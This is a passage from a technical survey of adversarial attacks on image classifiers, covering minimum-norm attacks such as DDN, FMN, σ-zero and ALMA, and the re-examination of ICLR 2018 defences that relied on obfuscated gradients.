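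The method was less effective for targeted attacks because it often failed to find an image that the target model assigned to the chosen class. In those cases the program submitted a training image of that class, which was far from the original but still counted as a success. The winner of the targeted track, Petuum-CMU, also computed its examples on adversarially trained surrogates, using FGSM, PGD and DeepFool.

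JeromeR's victory shows that DDN can be part of a strong attack on a model whose weights are hidden. It is weaker evidence about DDN itself, because the winning program also used single gradient steps, a varied set of surrogates and a separate refinement stage. Brendel and colleagues also ran gradient-based attacks with full access to the three best defences. The five leading untargeted attacks, limited to 1,000 queries, came much closer to those white-box results than the contest's baseline attacks did.

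## Fast minimum-norm attacks for other distance measures

DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, kept DDN's separate control of direction and length but changed how the attack enforces the length. Their attack, FMN, works for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2.

### Rescaling and projection

DDN multiplies the whole perturbation by a constant so that its length equals the current radius. This does not work for ℓ0, because a gradient step usually changes every value in the image and rescaling does not reduce the number of changed values. For ℓ1, rescaling can give the perturbation any norm, but it keeps all the tiny changes, whereas a good ℓ1 perturbation puts most of its budget on a few values.

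FMN projects instead, as PGD does, so it changes the perturbation only when the perturbation exceeds the budget. The table shows both rules applied to the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1), whose ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms are 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 4.

| Norm and budget | Rescaled | Projected | Projection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.2 | (0.2, −0.12, 0.04, −0.04) | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) | Cut off each value at ±ε |
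| ℓ2, 0.3 | (0.25, −0.15, 0.05, −0.05) | (0.25, −0.15, 0.05, −0.05) | Multiply by ε and divide by the length |
| ℓ1, 0.6 | (0.3, −0.18, 0.06, −0.06) | (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0) | Subtract the same amount from every absolute value, stopping at zero, until they add up to ε |
| ℓ0, 2 | impossible | (0.5, −0.3, 0, 0) | Keep the ε largest changes |

The two rules agree only for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, rescaling shrinks values that were already within the limit, which wastes budget.

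DDN and FMN also differ when the budget grows. DDN scales the old perturbation up to the new radius, while FMN leaves it unchanged so that the next gradient step can use the extra room. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling makes it harder for the attack to explore and find a good direction, especially for sparse norms.

### How FMN sets the budget and the direction

FMN works with the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class, written m below, which is positive while the classifier is right. The attack starts with no perturbation, and each step k first sets the budget εₖ by one of three rules:

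- If the classifier is right and no step has yet caused an error, εₖ = ‖δₖ₋₁‖p + m / ‖∇m‖q.
- If the classifier is right but an earlier step caused an error, εₖ = (1 + γₖ) · εₖ₋₁.
- If the classifier is wrong, εₖ is (1 − γₖ) · εₖ₋₁ or the smallest norm that has caused an error so far, whichever is lower.

The first rule estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the lead as a linear function of the image, so a perturbation of norm s can lower the lead by at most s · ‖∇m‖q, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. If the lead is 2 and the dual norm of its gradient is 4, the estimated distance is 2/4 = 0.5. If the lead at a perturbation of size 0.5 is then 0.4 and the dual norm is still 4, the next budget is 0.5 + 0.4/4 = 0.6. DeepFool uses the same linear approximation.

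The estimate saves many steps when the boundary is far away. If DDN started from a radius of 1 and increased it by 5% a step, it would need 51 steps to reach a distance of 12, a realistic ℓ1 distance for an MNIST network. Once the attack has found an error, a later failure probably means the budget is only slightly too small, so the second rule raises it by a small fraction.

The attack then moves the perturbation:

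δₖ = δₖ₋₁ − αₖ · ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂

After each step, FMN projects the result onto the budget and clips the image to the valid range. It divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm whichever norm it is minimising, so the step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. This makes the steps small in ℓ∞. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞, compared with 1 to 10 for the other norms.

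Both α and γ shrink along a cosine curve. For γ the formula is

γₖ = γ_K + ½ · (γ₀ − γ_K) · (1 + cos(πk/K))

where K is the number of steps, γ₀ is 0.05 or 0.3, and γ_K is 0.0001. By the end, the budget changes by about a hundredth of a percent per step, so the attack hardly moves back and forth across the boundary any more.

Pintor and colleagues list five differences from DDN:

1. FMN projects the perturbation instead of always rescaling it.
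2. It uses the logit difference instead of cross-entropy, because very confident networks affect it less.
3. It estimates the first budget, so the user does not have to choose one.
4. It shrinks γ during the run, while DDN keeps it fixed.
5. It can start from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class. A ten-step binary search between that image and the original finds a point near the boundary, and the remaining steps refine it.

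### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pintor and colleagues tested their attack on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. One MNIST network had no defence, and the other six were trained adversarially or for provable robustness. At 1,000 queries, they compared their attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack and DDN for ℓ2, and with two attacks that follow the decision boundary. The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB) starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface.

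They chose the settings in two ways. In the first, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. In the second, they used one setting for the whole dataset. The table gives median perturbation norms for untargeted attacks on two of the networks:

| Norm | Attack | Undefended MNIST, per image | Undefended MNIST, per dataset | Mądry and colleagues' MNIST, per image | Mądry and colleagues' MNIST, per dataset |
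|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | BB | 7 | 12 | 8 | 152 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 7 | 9 | 9 | 33 |
| ℓ1 | FAB | 6.60 | 8.66 | 3.08 | 225.7 |
| ℓ1 | BB | 6.26 | 10.60 | 5.81 | 49.83 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 5.57 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 4.18 |
| ℓ2 | BB | 1.43 | 1.75 | 1.34 | 1.82 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 2.01 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| ℓ∞ | BB | 0.138 | 0.159 | 0.330 | 0.336 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.339 | 0.357 |

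FMN's advantage was clearest in ℓ1, where it had the smallest median perturbation on all seven networks, even when every attack used its best settings for each image. On the two CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, its median was about 20% below that of the next-best attack.

With one setting per dataset, FMN's lead in the sparse norms became much larger because the other attacks got much worse. FAB's median ℓ1 perturbation on the MNIST network in the right-hand columns rose from 3.08 to 225.7, while FMN's rose from 2.95 to 4.18. Testing that network only with FAB at a single setting would overestimate its ℓ1 robustness about fiftyfold. The single-setting figures are more realistic because most researchers use one setting for all images. The per-image figures also required at least ten times as much computation as "1,000 queries" suggests.

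FMN only matched DDN in ℓ2. With one setting per dataset, each attack had the smaller median perturbation on three networks, and they tied on the seventh. DDN also took less time per query, 3.4 milliseconds compared with 4.5 on the undefended MNIST network.

For ℓ∞, FMN was slightly better than BB on most networks and slightly worse on one MNIST network. Pintor and colleagues suggest that FMN does worse on such networks because the loss surface around the original images is flat or noisy. To address this, they propose averaging gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the image.

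### ImageNet and PGD

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. They tuned both attacks on 20 images and ran them for 1,000 queries on 1,000 others. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded:

| Norm and budget | PGD, ResNet-18 | FMN, ResNet-18 | PGD, VGG-16 | FMN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 39.8 |
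| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0 | 55.2 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

PGD targets the stated budget and FMN does not, so PGD should have had an advantage. FMN still did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. However, this version of PGD is weak because it uses one step size for all images. The budgets are also extremely small. The ℓ∞ budget is about a tenth of one brightness level, so saving the image with 8 bits per channel would erase the perturbation. DDN avoids this problem by rounding at every step.

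### Tuning FMN automatically

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) keeps FMN's way of adjusting the budget but makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, giving 12 combinations. One of its three losses is Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). DLR divides the correct class's lead over the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change it.

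For each combination, HO-FMN runs 32 trials on the network under test. The first eight use nearly random settings. For the other 24, HO-FMN chooses which settings to try next using a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size from the settings. The attack starts with an unlimited budget and drops FMN's first-order estimate, which in preliminary tests helped in the early steps but hardly affected the final result.

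Mura and colleagues tested only the ℓ∞ norm, on nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained. On six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the best combination was ordinary gradient descent with the cosine schedule and the DLR loss. This is close to the original FMN but uses a different loss and adds some momentum. The tuned momentum factors for these six networks ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, all below the value near 1 that works best for transfer attacks.

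Tuning reduced the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN. Mura and colleagues also report that HO-FMN beat APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. That count uses the best of three HO-FMN combinations for each network and the better of two APGD versions. HO-FMN's top-ranked combination alone beat the better APGD version on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. It won on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

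On one batch of 128 images, HO-FMN took about 5 seconds to reach a median norm of 0.053, while APGD with a binary search over budgets took about 14.5 to 16 seconds to reach 0.054. These times exclude tuning, which took about 4.4 minutes per combination, or nearly an hour for all 12.

### A separate attack for ℓ0

FMN's ℓ0 version keeps the largest changes and discards the rest, but its gradient step does nothing to favour sparse perturbations. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, add a term to the loss that does. The count of changed values has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth function:

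ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a changed value, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack minimises the correct class's lead, which is set to zero once the classifier errs, plus the sum of these counts divided by the number of input values.

This resembles the Carlini–Wagner penalty but doesn't require a search for a weight. Once the classifier misclassifies the input, the lead term becomes zero and only the sparsity term has a gradient. The attack divides every gradient by its largest entry, so even a weak sparsity gradient produces a full-sized step. The search therefore alternates between causing an error and removing changes to the input.

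The smooth term alone leaves many tiny changes, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little after each step that fools the classifier, and falls a little after each step that does not. It plays a similar role to DDN's radius, but it limits how small a change may be instead of how long the perturbation may be.

Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks for 1,000 steps and measured the median number of changed values, counting each colour channel separately:

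| Network | FMN | BB from a misclassified image | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 24 | 89 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 58 | 31 | 23 |

BB came closest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on the last network it took 178 seconds per image, compared with 5.7 for σ-zero and 4.3 for FMN. The comparison with FMN is less clear, because Cinà and colleagues used FMN's default settings. On the network trained with extra unlabelled images, Pintor and colleagues measured an FMN median of 17 with settings tuned for the dataset and 11 with settings tuned for each image. The sets of test images differed, but σ-zero's advantage over a well-tuned FMN is probably smaller than in the table. σ-zero has the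 practical advantage of using the same settings on every network.

### Penalties that adjust their own weight

Two other attacks use a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did, but learn its weight during a single run. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to minimise a weighted sum of its size and a smooth loss based on the lead. The other adjusts the weights using the classifier's actual prediction instead of the smooth loss. It puts more weight on the loss after a step that leaves the classifier right, and more on size after a step that fools the classifier.

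For norms without a usable gradient, PDPGD first takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then shrinks the perturbation with a formula called a proximal operator. For ℓ1, the formula subtracts a fixed amount λ from every absolute value, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0), the same result as FMN's projection onto a budget of 0.6. FMN calculates the amount to subtract from a given budget, whereas PDPGD sets λ directly without fixing the resulting size. For ℓ0, the formula sets every change smaller than √(2λ) to zero.

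Matyasko and Chau tested three networks on each of three datasets and averaged robust accuracy over five perturbation budgets. PDPGD had the lowest average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and norm, but it often used far more computation. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, PDPGD with 100 restarts had an average of 35.9%, compared with 37.8% for a single run of DDN, but took about 60 times as long. The paper does not compare PDPGD with FMN, which appeared in the same year. In Cinà and colleagues' ℓ0 tests on the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, the median perturbation size was 63 for PDPGD and 26 for FMN.

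ALMA, the augmented-Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, minimises a distance plus a penalty function P of d, where d is the DLR version of the lead and is positive while the classifier is right:

P(d) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0, and μd / (1 − ρd) if d < 0

At each step the attack moves the weight μ towards the slope of P at the current d. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at d = 0.5 and 0.44 at d = −0.5, so the weight rises while the classifier is right and falls once it is wrong. Standard augmented-Lagrangian methods change the weight only after a complete inner minimisation, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps.

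Updating the weight at every step makes it spike, so ALMA smooths the updates. In its 1,000-step version, each new weight is 90% of the old weight plus 10% of the new slope. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final ℓ2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71. The second parameter, ρ, grows by 20% every ten steps if the attack has found no error and is not making progress.

In ℓ1, the comparison with FMN at 1,000 steps shows a trade-off between reliability and size. The medians are geometric means over several networks:

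| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN, success rate and median ℓ1 | 95.4%, 7.34 | 99.8%, 3.54 | 93.9%, 7.58 |
| ALMA, success rate and median ℓ1 | 100%, 7.16 | 100%, 3.69 | 100%, 12.10 |

On ImageNet, FMN's median perturbation was much smaller, but FMN found no adversarial example for 6% of images. The median does not reflect such failures if they affect fewer than half of the images. With only 100 steps, FMN's ℓ1 success rate on MNIST fell to 69.9%, while ALMA's was 99.9%.

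ALMA also works with distances that have no projection formula, as long as they have gradients. Rony and colleagues used it with CIEDE2000, a measure of how different two colours look to people, and with LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a neural network. On ImageNet, ALMA's median LPIPS distance was 0.011, compared with 0.021 for a Carlini–Wagner attack that used about five times as many gradients. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) handles such distances with a general-purpose constrained optimiser, but tests it only on the fixed-budget problem.

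### Minimum-norm attacks in 2026

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, reran FMN and two fixed-budget attacks with a cap on how far any single value could change. They project onto the ℓ1 budget, the cap and the valid pixel range together, because applying the cap after the ℓ1 projection can leave part of the budget unused. For the earlier perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1), with an ℓ1 budget of 0.6 and a cap of 0.2, projecting and then capping gives (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of only 0.4. The joint projection gives (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1), which uses the full 0.6. FMN can also leave part of its budget unused, because it clips to the pixel range after projecting.

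Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, capping the largest change at 32 brightness levels or fewer kept a median of 97% of the uncapped success rate. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 budget of 20, a cap of 8 levels lowered FMN's success rate only from 89.7% to 88.8%, while the typical largest change fell by 84%. Applying the joint projection at every step gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation. Results were less consistent on adversarially trained networks, so no single cap suits every test.

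Scionis and colleagues also tested their combinations of minimum-norm attacks against AutoAttack on 13 defended networks that they had not used to choose the combinations. They allowed 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. In ℓ2 the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks with 4,000 queries. In ℓ1 it did so on 8 networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000, and in ℓ∞ it did so on 10. Some attacks in the combinations ran for only 100 or 200 queries, because running them longer rarely found a smaller perturbation.

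The choice of budget also affects how defences rank. When Scionis and colleagues changed the ℓ2 budget from RobustBench's standard value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

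## The re-examination of nine ICLR 2018 defences

Every white-box attack described so far uses a gradient to choose its direction, so gradient masking can defeat it without making the classifier robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured how common gradient masking was among the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

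Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defences with proofs, and also ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box security. They found that seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the norm and budget used in each defence's paper.

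### Shattered gradients

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative. *Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of the entries, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps.

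Buckman and colleagues therefore built their own attack for encoded images. They reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which multiplies derivatives from the output back to the input. BPDA runs the forward pass through the real defence. On the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step with a similar smooth function. For thermometer encoding, that function is a ramp for each entry:

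τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

Rounding the ramp up gives the exact encoding; the paper's formula rounds down, which would give only zeros. For a pixel at 0.66, the first six ramps have slope 1 and the others slope 0, so the pixel's approximate gradient is the sum of the loss gradients for the first six entries. The approximation is crude, and BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but the errors average out well enough over many steps.

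Many defences clean the image with a function g before classifying it. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1 and use the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. This version of the attack broke JPEG compression. The attacker still has to use the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

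BPDA reduced a network with thermometer encoding alone to 1% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255. With adversarial training added, accuracy at 0.031 was 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to training against a weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

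The same pattern appeared in *Keep It Real* (2025), which tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Two models with more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under the same attacks.

### Stochastic gradients

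A randomised defence gives a different gradient on every pass. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that switches off a random subset of the activations in each layer, keeping large ones more often. It divides each activation it keeps by the probability of keeping it, which preserves the activation's average value. For example, an activation that makes up 1% of its layer's total magnitude has a 63% chance of being drawn at least once in 100 random draws, and the defence multiplies it by 1.58 if it is drawn.

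A single gradient describes only one random version of the network. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many versions, using the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where t is the random part of the defence. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, which cuts the random error by a factor of about three. They also had to repair a numerical fault, because dividing by survival probabilities close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

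Averaging alone does not explain that result. Athalye and colleagues state that Dhillon and colleagues tested only one-step attacks, but the original paper also includes an iterative attack that averages ten gradients at each step. The defended network kept 76.7% accuracy against that attack at a budget of four brightness levels, or about 0.016. The attack took only four steps of one level each, while Athalye and colleagues used at least 100 steps. The number of steps and the numerical repair probably account for much of the difference, though the networks may also have differed.

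Another defence resized each ImageNet image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and padded it with zeros to 331 × 331 pixels, placing it at a random position. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the defence, attacked a small fixed set of them and called an attack on many more computationally impossible. EOT can draw a few new combinations at every step, so it doesn't need to cover them all. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

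### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Defences that run a long computation before classifying can make gradients vanish or explode. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to find the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂², then classifies G(z) instead of x. This is meant to discard any perturbation that the generator cannot reproduce.

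An attacker who differentiates through the whole search has to multiply derivatives across all of the search's steps. If each of 200 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it would remain. Samangouei and colleagues listed this difficulty as one of the defence's advantages against gradient-based attacks.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the adversarial image as x′ = h(z), choosing h so that the defence would leave x′ unchanged, and then searches over z. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the search becomes a Carlini–Wagner penalty attack:

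minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Each gradient passes through the generator only once. The attack found an adversarial example for every image, with perturbations only about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial images, and a perfect version of the defence would not stop them.

However, those images did not fool the actual defence, because its gradient descent is imperfect and alters even images that the generator can produce exactly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual defence with BPDA, which reduced accuracy only to 55%, a result they count as a partial success. The remaining accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, since it depends on the defence not working as designed.

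### Reported and re-measured accuracy

The table compares each defence's reported accuracy under attack with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured. Budgets are ℓ∞ unless stated, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Some of the reported figures come from RobustML, a public list of defences and their claims.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, alone | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
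| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 79% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 of 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | no accuracy claimed | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, about 0.015 | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
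| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Only the last two defences held. Both train on adversarial examples and leave the classifier's gradients usable. Cascade adversarial training held because its paper had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed little robustness. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

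Some papers made higher claims for other versions of their defences. RobustML lists claims of 70% for PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean the input, and 86% for random resizing and padding. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

Any accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a weakness in the new attacks could only have made the re-measured figures too high. Athalye and Carlini (2018) report in their conference slides that they reproduced the original results with the original, weaker attacks and showed their findings to the defences' authors.

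The detector needed a different approach. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) computes a score from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours, measured inside the network:

LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k))

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a score of 1.4, while neighbours at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 16. Adversarial images tended to have higher scores. The paper also reports a Carlini–Wagner attack penalising high scores that failed on every CIFAR-10 image when the detector used all the network's layers.

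That attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so its failure suggested that the search was faulty. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image, so a gradient based on the current ones misleads the attack. They then ignored the detector and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, and the detector classified 97% of these images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The detector was not intended as a defence.

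### Why momentum and decoupling do not help

Momentum and direction–norm decoupling make better use of a gradient, but they cannot add information that the gradient lacks. If every gradient is exactly zero, MI-FGSM's running sum stays at zero and the attack never changes the input. If the gradient is only a tiny rounding error, normalisation scales it up to a full-length step in a meaningless direction.

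DDN also has a problem because its radius depends only on the prediction. The radius grows by 5% at each step while the classifier is right, so it would reach 131 after 100 steps, but the largest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 55. DDN might eventually find an error far from the original image, and the large distance would look like robustness.

Randomised defences are a partial exception, because their gradients are informative on average. Momentum accumulates gradients from several steps, each with its own random draw, so it partly averages out the randomness, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. But each gradient is taken at a different point, and a ten-step attack computes only ten of them.

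*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this problem in classifiers for voting data. Many of their predictions were so confident that rounding in the computer's arithmetic produced outputs of exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, with zero gradients. On one network, the success of APGD, which uses momentum, did not rise steadily with the perturbation budget. The paper fixed the problem by modifying the loss. Athalye and colleagues similarly consider the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack at all. An attacker has to restore a useful gradient before momentum or decoupling can make the search more efficient.

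### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack breaks more images than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
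- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each result contradicts something that should hold for a working search.

Several of the original papers already contained results suggesting that their attacks were too weak. Examples transferred from another network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67% accuracy, while the white-box attack left it at about 80%. Dhillon and colleagues measured 50.8% accuracy under transferred examples and 76.7% under their own white-box attack at the same perturbation budget. They attributed the difference to the white-box attack being noisy and computationally demanding. RobustML lists their claim as 51%, which matches the transfer result. Against Defense-GAN, an attack with no limit on perturbation size caused errors on at most 30% of images.

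The absence of these signs proves much less. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) noticed that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Their counterexample was parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. The paper that introduced this defence had reported none of the five signs.

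Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with one form of it. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The other forms of noise showed the same pattern under PGD, as did a vision transformer. Popovic and colleagues take the claim that the defence passes the checklist from the original paper, but their own results show that averaging removes its advantage. They recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist and warn that even this may miss some cases.

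Researchers still use the checklist in this way. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, cites the weakness of transfer attacks as evidence against masking, along with other gradient checks, and leaves the full AutoAttack test for later. Transfer attacks can be weak even when masking is present, because the surrogate may be too different from the target.

*DRIFT* (2025) checks gradients more directly by comparing the computed gradient with the measured change in loss when the image moves a short distance, and finds a close match. This check can expose a wrong gradient, but a correct gradient may still be a poor guide for an attack, as on the sharply curved loss surfaces that Tramèr and colleagues found.

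### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, changed how a classifier learns but not its architecture. Half the time, the network picks a class at random according to its own probabilities. The other half, it picks uniformly at random to encourage exploration. It receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary supervised training.

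They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, using a six-layer convolutional network. The table gives accuracy in percent. The transfer rows use adversarial examples made on the two supervised networks, and a star marks a network attacked with its own examples.

| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
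|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74 | 88.50 | 90.11 | 87.63 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.00 | 55.77 | 4.96 | 48.63 |
| Transfer from supervised, ℓ2 7.0 | 5.81* | 8.29 | 9.53 | 30.88 |
| Transfer from supervised adversarial, ℓ2 7.0 | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.74* | 22.56 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 | 25.08 | 38.49 |
| AutoAttack, first attack | 15.42 | 16.71 | 24.87 | 36.27 |
| AutoAttack, last column | 11.60 | 11.96 | 19.55 | 32.41 |

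Without adversarial training, the advantage of reinforcement learning comes almost entirely from making adversarial examples harder to find. At an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, PGD left 55.77% accuracy, but examples from the supervised network reduced it to 8.29%. One warning sign is that this black-box attack did far better than the white-box one. Another is that raising the budget from 0.5 to 7.0 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 71.17% to 55.77%. Zou and colleagues also conclude that this training hides adversarial examples from the search without removing them.

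The PGD attack was probably also weak against the supervised network, which kept 53.86% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Rony and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had a different architecture, kept 0.1% accuracy under DDN at the same budget.

Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. Successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the supervised network but about −0.2 on the network trained by reinforcement learning, so the search on the second network kept partly reversing itself. Momentum might help, because adding up gradients cancels the reversals and keeps whatever direction they share. APGD, which uses momentum and shrinks its steps, left the two networks within about 1.3 points of each other. But they did not test momentum or DDN separately, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

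The AutoAttack results are also hard to compare with the PGD results. The paper gives a budget of 7.0 for CIFAR-10 without stating the norm. The supervised network's accuracy was 11.60% under AutoAttack and 5.00% under PGD, which should not happen if both attacks used the same norm and budget.

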